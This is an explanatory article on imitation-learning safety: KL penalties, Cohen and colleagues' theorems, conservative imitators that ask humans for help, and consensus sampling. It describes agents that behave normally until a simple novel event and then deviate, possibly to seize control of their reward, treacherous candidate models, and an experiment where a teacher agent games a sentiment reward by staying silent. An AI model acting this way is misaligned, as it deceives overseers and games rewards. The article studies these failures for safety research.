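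The excess can be large even when the prior correctly describes how clerks vary. Under the Beta(0.01, 1) prior, a mixture trained on the million actions without a deletion gives deletion a probability of 10⁻⁸. This probability is an average over clerks, and it comes mostly from the few who delete relatively often. About 94% of clerks with no deletions in a million actions would delete less than a tenth as often as the mixture, so the ratio bound with C = 10 would fail for them. Under the uniform prior, it would fail for about 10% of such clerks.

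### Training an agent to stay close to an imitator

Developers rarely use a language model as a pure imitator. After it learns to predict text, they usually train it further by *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions that earn high rewards more probable. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on this kind of training.

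The penalty is typically based on KL(agent‖imitator), where the agent is the model being trained and the imitator is the reference. KL(agent‖human) would be more useful for safety, but *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that it cannot be calculated from demonstrations.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen and colleagues) shows that an agent can be close to an imitator of a human without being close to the human, even when the imitator is close to the human. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the *triangle inequality*, the rule that if two towns on a map are each within 5 km of a third, they are within 10 km of each other. The proof adds an agent to the earlier example of an imitator that, once in a thousand times, takes an action the human never takes. If the agent behaves exactly like the imitator, KL(agent‖imitator) is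 zero and KL(human‖imitator) is about 0.001, but KL(agent‖human) is infinite. Making the action rarer reduces KL(human‖imitator), but KL(agent‖human) remains infinite.

A ratio bound on the imitator would solve this problem. If m(a) ≤ C · h(a) for every action, replacing the imitator's probabilities with the human's raises the log ratio by at most ln C, so

KL(agent‖human) ≤ KL(agent‖imitator) + ln C.

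With C = 1,000, an agent within 10 nats of the imitator would be within 16.9 nats of the human. Without such a bound, reinforcement learning can make actions common when the imitator gives them only slightly too much probability. An agent that always takes an action to which the imitator gives probability p is ln(1/p) nats from the imitator. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows the agent to always take an action that the imitator takes once in 22,000 times, and a limit of 20 nats allows one that the imitator takes once in 485 million.

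Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more probable, even if the imitator is perfect.

### Simple behaviour after a new event

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*, a Bayesian mixture whose candidates include every policy that a computer program can carry out. A program L bits long has prior weight 2^(−L), so simpler policies start with more weight. No computer can run this method exactly, but it serves as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

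Suppose an event happens for the first time in the agent's history. The theorem says that some policy can then earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator. Its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life is at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, where

Δ = K(event) + K(reward) + K(target) + d.

Here K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x. The target encodes how much reward the policy must earn, and d is a constant for the code that combines the parts. The human policy does not appear in the formula, so the limit is the same even if the demonstrators would never behave this way.

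The proof modifies every candidate program so that it acts like the original until the event happens, then switches to a reward-seeking policy that earns more than the target. This takes at most Δ extra bits, so each modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's prior weight. Both versions make the same predictions before the event, so no demonstration can change the ratio between their weights. When the event happens, the modified programs still have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The mixture therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, which limits the KL divergence to Δ bits.

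The original and modified programs produce identical records until one does something that the other would not. An agent can exploit this by imitating people, which incurs no KL penalty, until something simple and new happens, and then deviating as far as its KL limit allows. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about agents that could keep their reward near its maximum only by taking control of the reward from people. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a different weakness of KL penalties, which arises when the reward has rare but enormous errors. Bounding the reward prevents that weakness but not the exploit described above, because the theorem already assumes that total reward lies between 0 and 1.

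The theorem does not give a value for Δ. If the programs took 1,000 bits in total, the limit would be 693 nats. That is very loose for a short conversation, but over a lifetime of a million actions it averages only 0.0007 nats per action.

The result can hold alongside Cohen and Hutter's argument that an imitator would prefer simpler explanations of human behaviour to one in which the human occasionally plans like a perfect optimizer, although the two seem to conflict. If Δ is 100 bits, the guaranteed weight on the switch to reward-seeking is only about 10⁻³⁰, so an imitator acting alone could still practically never switch. Reinforcement learning could nevertheless make reward-seeking routine with a KL divergence of 69 nats from the imitator.

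More demonstrations can raise Δ by making simple events familiar, so that only more complicated ones are still new, but this happens very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. Their proof uses events of the form "step number T has arrived". Some enormous numbers, such as 10^(10^10), have very short descriptions, so there is always a future step that can be described simply.

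That milestone may be far beyond the lifetime of any real agent, so the proof does not show how soon an agent would meet a suitable event. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model described in January 2024 that is far weaker than current models. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, another program scored how positive the reply sounded, between 0 and 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

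The imitator in this experiment was Mixtral. The agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation, and its design enforced the limit directly. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the conversation. It used most of its budget to start this pattern. Once both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole budget on the same strategy but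 was only moderately successful.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two teachers, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Teachers compared | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and original Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent and original Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
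| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling the conversation's length without raising the budget did not make the agents behave more normally. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence, not the average per token.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agent was further from people than from Mixtral. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, an agent that always does something people do in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations must be more than 10 nats from them. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, KL(agent‖human) is above 10 nats even though KL(agent‖Mixtral) is at most 10.

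This is a reasonable guess, but the calculation is exact only for an agent that is silent in every conversation. If the agent were silent in half of them, the frequency among people would have to be below about one in 2 billion to guarantee the same conclusion. Training text may also contain blank templates and broken transcripts, which would make silent teachers more common in the text than in real classrooms.

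The experiment confirms only part of the theory. The theorem would require a strategy that is simple because it earns the most reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence, which is simple and probably earns the most reward here, is not simple for that reason. They also note that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that the model and its training were too weak to show the full failure. Their 2025 version still proposes replacing the Bayesian imitator with a more pessimistic one that asks for help when uncertain.

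On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues doubted that imitation is fundamentally more limited than reward. The reader argued that a situation familiar enough for past rewards to be a guide is probably also familiar enough for normal behaviour to be predictable. Another reader replied that rewards can apply more widely. For example, people might reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps that no person would take.

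A third reader compared the silent teacher to the small changes that can make an image classifier fail, and suggested also applying the KL penalty to summaries of conversations. A summary such as "the teacher never answers" would group many different transcripts into one class that people could count. About 66,000 recorded conversations without a silent teacher would show, with 95% confidence, that human teachers stay silent in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations. But researchers would know to count silent teachers only after the agent had become one.

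## An imitator that takes its lowest estimate and otherwise asks the human

A Bayesian mixture averages its candidates' predictions, so a few bad candidates can make an action more probable for the imitator than for the human. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed a conservative imitator that uses the lowest plausible prediction for each action. These predictions usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human to choose.

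### How the imitator chooses

As with the mixture, the designer lists candidate human policies with prior weights, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the human chooses an action. It does not update them after its own actions, because those carry no information about the human.

The imitator then ranks the candidates by weight and keeps a *top set*. A candidate is in this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it. The designer picks α, and a smaller α keeps more candidates.

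The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives it. The probability left over, θ, is the chance that it asks the human. Suppose three candidates remain for a clerk:

| | File | Email | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Candidate 2 | 88% | 11.9% | 0.1% |
| Candidate 3 | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Lowest estimate | 85% | 10% | 0% |

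The lowest estimates add up to 95%, so θ is 5%. The imitator never deletes by itself, because candidate 1 never deletes. If candidate 2 is the real clerk, a deletion happens only when the imitator asks and the clerk then deletes. That happens once in 20,000 actions, compared with once in 1,000 when the clerk works alone.

In the paper's example, a travel agent tells a restaurant team whether each client's restaurant needs vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and an Instagrammable look. For each of three clients and each requirement, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, candidate policies. Clients quit when their recommendations clearly no longer match their tastes. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single restaurant without one.

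In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. About three-eighths of the steps involved a client, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations. After 1,000 steps of one run, the top candidates still gave one recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

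The example includes actions the agent never takes, but no very rare ones. Any recommendation the agent could make for a client has a probability of at least 1/81.

### The limit on the probability ratio

While the true human policy is in the top set, the lowest estimate for an action cannot exceed the human's probability h(a). Asking the human adds θ · h(a). The total probability of the action is therefore

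m(a) ≤ h(a) + θ · h(a) = (1 + θ) · h(a).

If candidate 1 is the real clerk, the total probability of an email is 10% plus 5% of 10%, or 10.5%, which is exactly 1.05 times the clerk's own probability of 10%.

Over a whole history, the ratio is at most the product of the factors (1 + θ), and an upper limit is the kind that matters for safety. The environment's responses cancel as long as the environment and the human react to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. If θ is 1% at each of 100 steps, the ratio is at most 2.7, and if θ is 5%, it is at most about 130.

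The inequality also makes the KL penalty work, which it failed to do with an ordinary mixture. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent within 10 nats of the lowest estimates is also within 10 nats of the human, provided the true policy is in the top set. The agent must be able to stop and ask the human, because there may be no complete policy that close to the lowest estimates.

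### What the theorems guarantee

Let K be the number of actions and w the prior weight of the true human policy. Theorem 1 in the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda states that the sum of θ³ over the imitator's entire lifetime is on average at most

s = K · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

The imitator may never stop asking the human, but it must ask less often over time. The cube appears because the proof bounds the squared disagreement between candidates only at steps where the human acts, which happens with probability θ.

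Theorem 2 states that the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the policy's starting weight. The true policy is in the top set as long as its weight is at least α. The inverse of that weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w.

Theorem 5 concerns a bad event that the human would cause within t steps with probability P. Let p be the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the top set. Then

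p ≤ t²s / [ln(t²s/(27P)) − 3 · ln ln(1 + (t²s)^(1/3)/(3P^(1/3)))]³.

The proof starts from the product of the factors (1 + θ), which is at most e raised to the sum of θ. Over t steps, that sum is at most t^(2/3) times the cube root of the sum of θ³. If the limit s applied to every history, the ratio would be at most e^((t²s)^(1/3)).

But s limits only an average, and the bad event might happen mainly in unusual histories where the imitator asks far more than normal. In histories that contain the event, the average sum of θ³ could be as high as s/p. The proof therefore gives only

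p ≤ P · e^((t²s/p)^(1/3)).

Solving this for p gives Theorem 5. For very small P, the limit on p is roughly t²s/(ln(1/P))³, which is why the guarantee is called *polylogarithmic*. Squaring the human's probability, say from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, makes the limit only eight times smaller.

With 10 actions, w = 10⁻³ and α = 10⁻⁵, s is about 2.4 × 10²⁰. At one action per second, the imitator could ask about every action for 7.6 trillion years without violating the bound in Theorem 1. The cube root of s is about 6.2 million, so even for a single step, Theorem 5 gives an upper limit below 1 on p only when the human's probability is below about e^(−6.2 million), or one in 10^(2.7 million).

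There is also a 1% chance (α/w) that the true policy leaves the top set at some point, and then none of these limits applies. Lowering α to 10⁻¹² reduces this chance to one in a billion but makes s 10²¹ times larger.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest letting the human take the first actions, so that the true policy has a much larger weight when the imitator starts. If half the candidates confidently predict one action and half another, a single human action nearly doubles that weight. But even if w reaches one half and α is 0.005, Theorem 5 doesn't constrain a single step unless the human's probability is below about e^(−1,700).

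These figures describe the worst case the proof allows. For a single step, the basic inequality keeps the ratio below 2, since θ is at most 1. Over t steps it gives a bound of 2^t, and with the numbers above, Theorem 5 improves on that only after about 7 × 10²⁰ steps. In the travel-agent example, if the candidates start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The actual sum was at most about 487 on average, because θ³ never exceeds θ.

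The limit on the ratio for a whole history is loose even in that example. If the values of θ add up to 487, the product of the factors (1 + θ) is at least 2⁴⁸⁷, or about 10¹⁴⁷. Only a very unusual history could have a ratio near that size, because the average ratio over the human's own histories is at most 1.

A designer could get a much better guarantee by using the fact that the imitator computes θ before every action. When the human is certain to choose, the ratio for that step is exactly 1. So the human could take every action where θ is above one in 10,000, and take over permanently before the product of the remaining factors exceeds C. It follows from the basic inequality that

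m(E) ≤ C · h(E) + α/w for every event E.

With C = 1,000, the imitator could act with little help for at least 69,000 steps. This result has the same form as the weakened bound from ordinary training, but the designer can shrink the slack by choosing a smaller α instead of collecting more demonstrations. The human then has to do more work, and nothing guarantees that θ will soon become small enough for the imitator to be useful.

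### Realizability in place of data

This guarantee is consistent with the proof about Ann, who sometimes takes an action, and Ben, who never does. Suppose both are in the top set and Ann deletes the archive once in a million actions. The lowest estimate for deletion is zero, so the imitator never deletes by itself. It asks the human with the leftover probability, which is one in a million. If the human is Ann, a deletion happens only when the imitator asks and she then deletes, which is once in a trillion actions. If the human is Ben, it never happens. The ratio is at most 1 in both cases, and no one has to find out whether the human is Ann or Ben.

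The conservative imitator can also take an action that never appears in the record if every candidate in the top set gives it some probability. If the lowest estimate is one in a billion, the imitator takes the action with that probability. The ratio bound then requires the human's probability to be about that high too. No demonstration has shown that it is; this follows from realizability, the assumption that the true policy is one of the candidates.

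If the designer had left Ben and everyone like him off the list, the imitator might sometimes delete the archive while imitating him, and the ratio would be infinite. The same could happen if Ben were on the list with a prior weight below α. So the designer needs a list that contains the true policy and a lower bound on that policy's prior weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they have no general guidance for estimating that weight.

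The broadest list contains every policy that a computer program can carry out, with prior weights like those in Solomonoff induction. This makes realizability much more plausible but makes w tiny. A program of only 100 bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. Because α must be smaller than w, s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴.

They also acknowledge that realizability is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They consider it plausible, but have not proved, that the imitator will rarely cause a particular bad event if the best approximation on the list rarely causes it. That would limit how often the event happens, which may be enough for safety, but it would not limit the ratio.

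### How many questions the human must answer

The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* announced the result in 2021. The *inner alignment problem* is that training may select a model with goals of its own, which behaves well until it has a good opportunity to act on them. Here, such a model would be a candidate that predicts the human perfectly until a critical moment and then predicts something harmful. The imitator is supposed to guard against such candidates by asking the human whenever they disagree with the true policy.

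One commenter objected that this could take far too many questions. Suppose there are N equally weighted candidates and each bad one makes its harmful prediction at a different time. Each question then eliminates only one candidate, so the imitator needs about N questions, which equals 1/w. The commenter thought w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a realistic model of a person.

Michael Cohen agreed that the number of questions could be this large, and said the proven limit was even worse. But he expected most wrong candidates to fail early and in large groups, so the number would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. After that, it would depend on the total weight of the treacherous candidates divided by the weight of the true policy.

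They disagreed about the size of that ratio. The commenter argued that if models take a trillion bits to describe, the true policy could easily need 100 more bits than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio around 2¹⁰⁰. Cohen guessed that the true policy would be simpler, because a treacherous candidate must work out what the human would do and also decide when to deviate. The commenter replied that a program can be shorter than one of its subroutines, for example if it generates the subroutine from a compressed description.

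Another participant sketched a method for a human who always acts the same way in a given situation. If treacherous candidates have total weight at most ε and the true policy has weight at least δ, the method needs around ln(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. The first commenter expected this to rise to about (ε/δ)² for a human who acts randomly. If ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰, neither number of questions is practical. The participants had no data on ε/δ, so this part of the argument rests on intuitions about program length.

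The first commenter also asked how many questions it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the human's, where ε now stands for the permitted excess. The commenter suggested at least 1/ε. Cohen thought such a bound was achievable but had not proved one. He was 75% confident that the published bound was loose because of the proof, not the algorithm.

Another objection was that the top set could exclude the true policy if α is too large. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ equally weighted candidates, and all but the true one wait until the human is distracted and then have the imitator kill the human. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set can hold only 10,000 candidates and would probably leave out the true policy. Every candidate in the set would then choose the killing, so the imitator would not ask the human. With α = 10⁻¹¹, every candidate stays in the top set, and the true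 policy's disagreement prevents the killing. Cohen answered that α must be small enough, and that the imitator may then ask rarely but will ask at the right times.

### Rare situations and rare choices

An action can be rare because the situation that calls for it is rare, or because people seldom choose it even when the situation arises. Suppose two clerks each delete an archive once in a million actions. The first receives an old archive for review once in 100,000 actions and deletes it 10% of the time. The second always has access to an archive and deletes it once in a million opportunities.

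An auditor can stage the situation for the first clerk. Presenting 1,000 old archives would produce about 100 deletions, enough to estimate the 10% quite well, while collecting that many from ordinary work would take about 100 million demonstrations. For the second clerk, 1,000 staged opportunities would almost certainly produce no deletion, because N now counts the staged opportunities and the clerk's probability of deleting is still far below 1/N. The auditor would need millions of opportunities, as before.

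The conservative imitator's questions have the same strength and weakness. Candidates that agree about routine work may disagree completely about what a clerk does when the fire alarm rings, so θ is close to 1 and the human's answer is informative. But if candidates disagree only about whether the clerk deletes the archive once in a million actions or never, θ is about one in a million. Even when the imitator asks, the human's answer is a deletion at most once in a million times, so the imitator would see a deletion at most about once in a trillion steps.

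The imitator remains safe in this case because it does not delete archives by itself. But it also loses useful rare human choices, such as an unusual idea that people have once in a million attempts. If the candidates disagree about how often people have the idea, the imitator uses the lowest estimate.

Staging also has practical limits. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, an imitator could ask how the demonstrator would act in any of a fixed set of situations, and it concentrated its questions on those with the most at stake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite these experiments but point out that many situations cannot be simulated accurately. Their example is a sales representative who emails potential clients, because nobody can restart a relationship with a real client or simulate every client's needs. Nobody can stage total control over humanity either, and people who know that a situation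 is staged may not behave as they would in a real one.

### Acting on the worst plausible prediction of harm

A related method uses the highest plausible estimate of harm instead of the lowest plausible estimate of an action's probability. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, described an agent that seeks rewards but plans for the worst of its most likely models of the world, and sometimes defers to a mentor. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of set of most likely models to check an agent's proposed actions.

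They compare the method to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, although nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the member with the correct theory. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts cannot be below the correct one. Formally, if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

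true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the top set

at every step and for every action under consideration. If three theories in the top set give a command a 0.001%, 0.01% and 2% chance of causing harm, a system with a limit of 1% would block it.

This method avoids comparing the agent with a human, and it could approve a useful action that no person has ever taken. But the theories must predict harm, so the designers need data about what counts as harmful, and Bengio and colleagues leave producing those data to future work. They don't require a formal definition of harm, because different interpretations can be separate theories. A ratio bound requires neither data about harm nor an interpretation of it, because it covers every event.

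The true theory may also be indistinguishable from a false one that could lead to harm. One theory might predict whether harm occurs, and another whether the system's records show harm. Their predictions are identical until something interferes with the records. If α is small enough, both theories very probably stay in the top set until then, so the system could still reject an action that counts as tampering under the first theory.

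The main practical problem is excessive caution. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose among 10 options whose average rewards depended on 10 hidden yes-or-no values. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. The check blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simpler check based on the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

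### Versions that a computer could run

The travel-agent imitator could track half a million candidates because they had a very simple structure. No one can do the same for every plausible policy of a human writer or engineer. Cohen and colleagues call a practical approximation an open question. They think a group of separately trained models might help, but where catastrophes are possible, they would not rely on one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. A commenter on the 2021 post also worried that neural networks trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes. Cohen replied that he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

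Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a method that needs only a few models whose output probabilities a computer can evaluate. It picks one of k models at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for that answer) / (average of all k probabilities).

After rejecting R answers, the method returns no answer. Suppose s = 2 and three models give an answer probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 30%. The method accepts that answer about 1% of the time, because only one model gives it a high probability. With s = 1 and R = 1, the method returns each answer with the lowest probability that any model gives it, as the conservative imitator does.

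Kalai and colleagues prove that, for every set of harmful answers, the method's probability of producing one is at most R times the average for the s safest models. Nobody needs to know which models those are or which answers are harmful. If each of s models satisfied a ratio bound with constant C, the method would satisfy one with constant RC. The guarantee therefore depends on some models being safe rather than on one candidate being exactly right.

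That assumption is hard to check for imitators of people. If every model has learned from the same demonstrations and gives unseen actions too much probability, even the lowest estimate will be too high. Adding more such models would not help.

The method also needs the models to give substantial probability to the same answers. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 20%, the method fails to answer at most 0.9^R of the time, or about 0.5% for R = 50. But for long texts, the overlap between ordinary language models can shrink exponentially with length, and the method would then almost never answer. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better for short or tightly constrained answers.

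*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant that answers more often. After R rejections, it tosses a coin to decide whether to give no answer or return one of the rejected answers, chosen from those that came closest to passing the test.

Another approach replaces the list of candidates with a measure of similarity between situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies an agent that asks a mentor when it meets a situation unlike those it has seen. If what the agent learns in one situation applies to others, but less reliably the less similar they are, then under this and other standard assumptions its average reward per step approaches the mentor's and its questions become increasingly rare, even though some mistakes are irreversible.

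The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on total reward lost over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10, reducing the bound on average loss per step tenfold takes 10²² times as many steps. The result also concerns expected reward, not a probability ratio, so an agent could satisfy it while doing something the mentor never does, as long as it did so too rarely to affect the average much.
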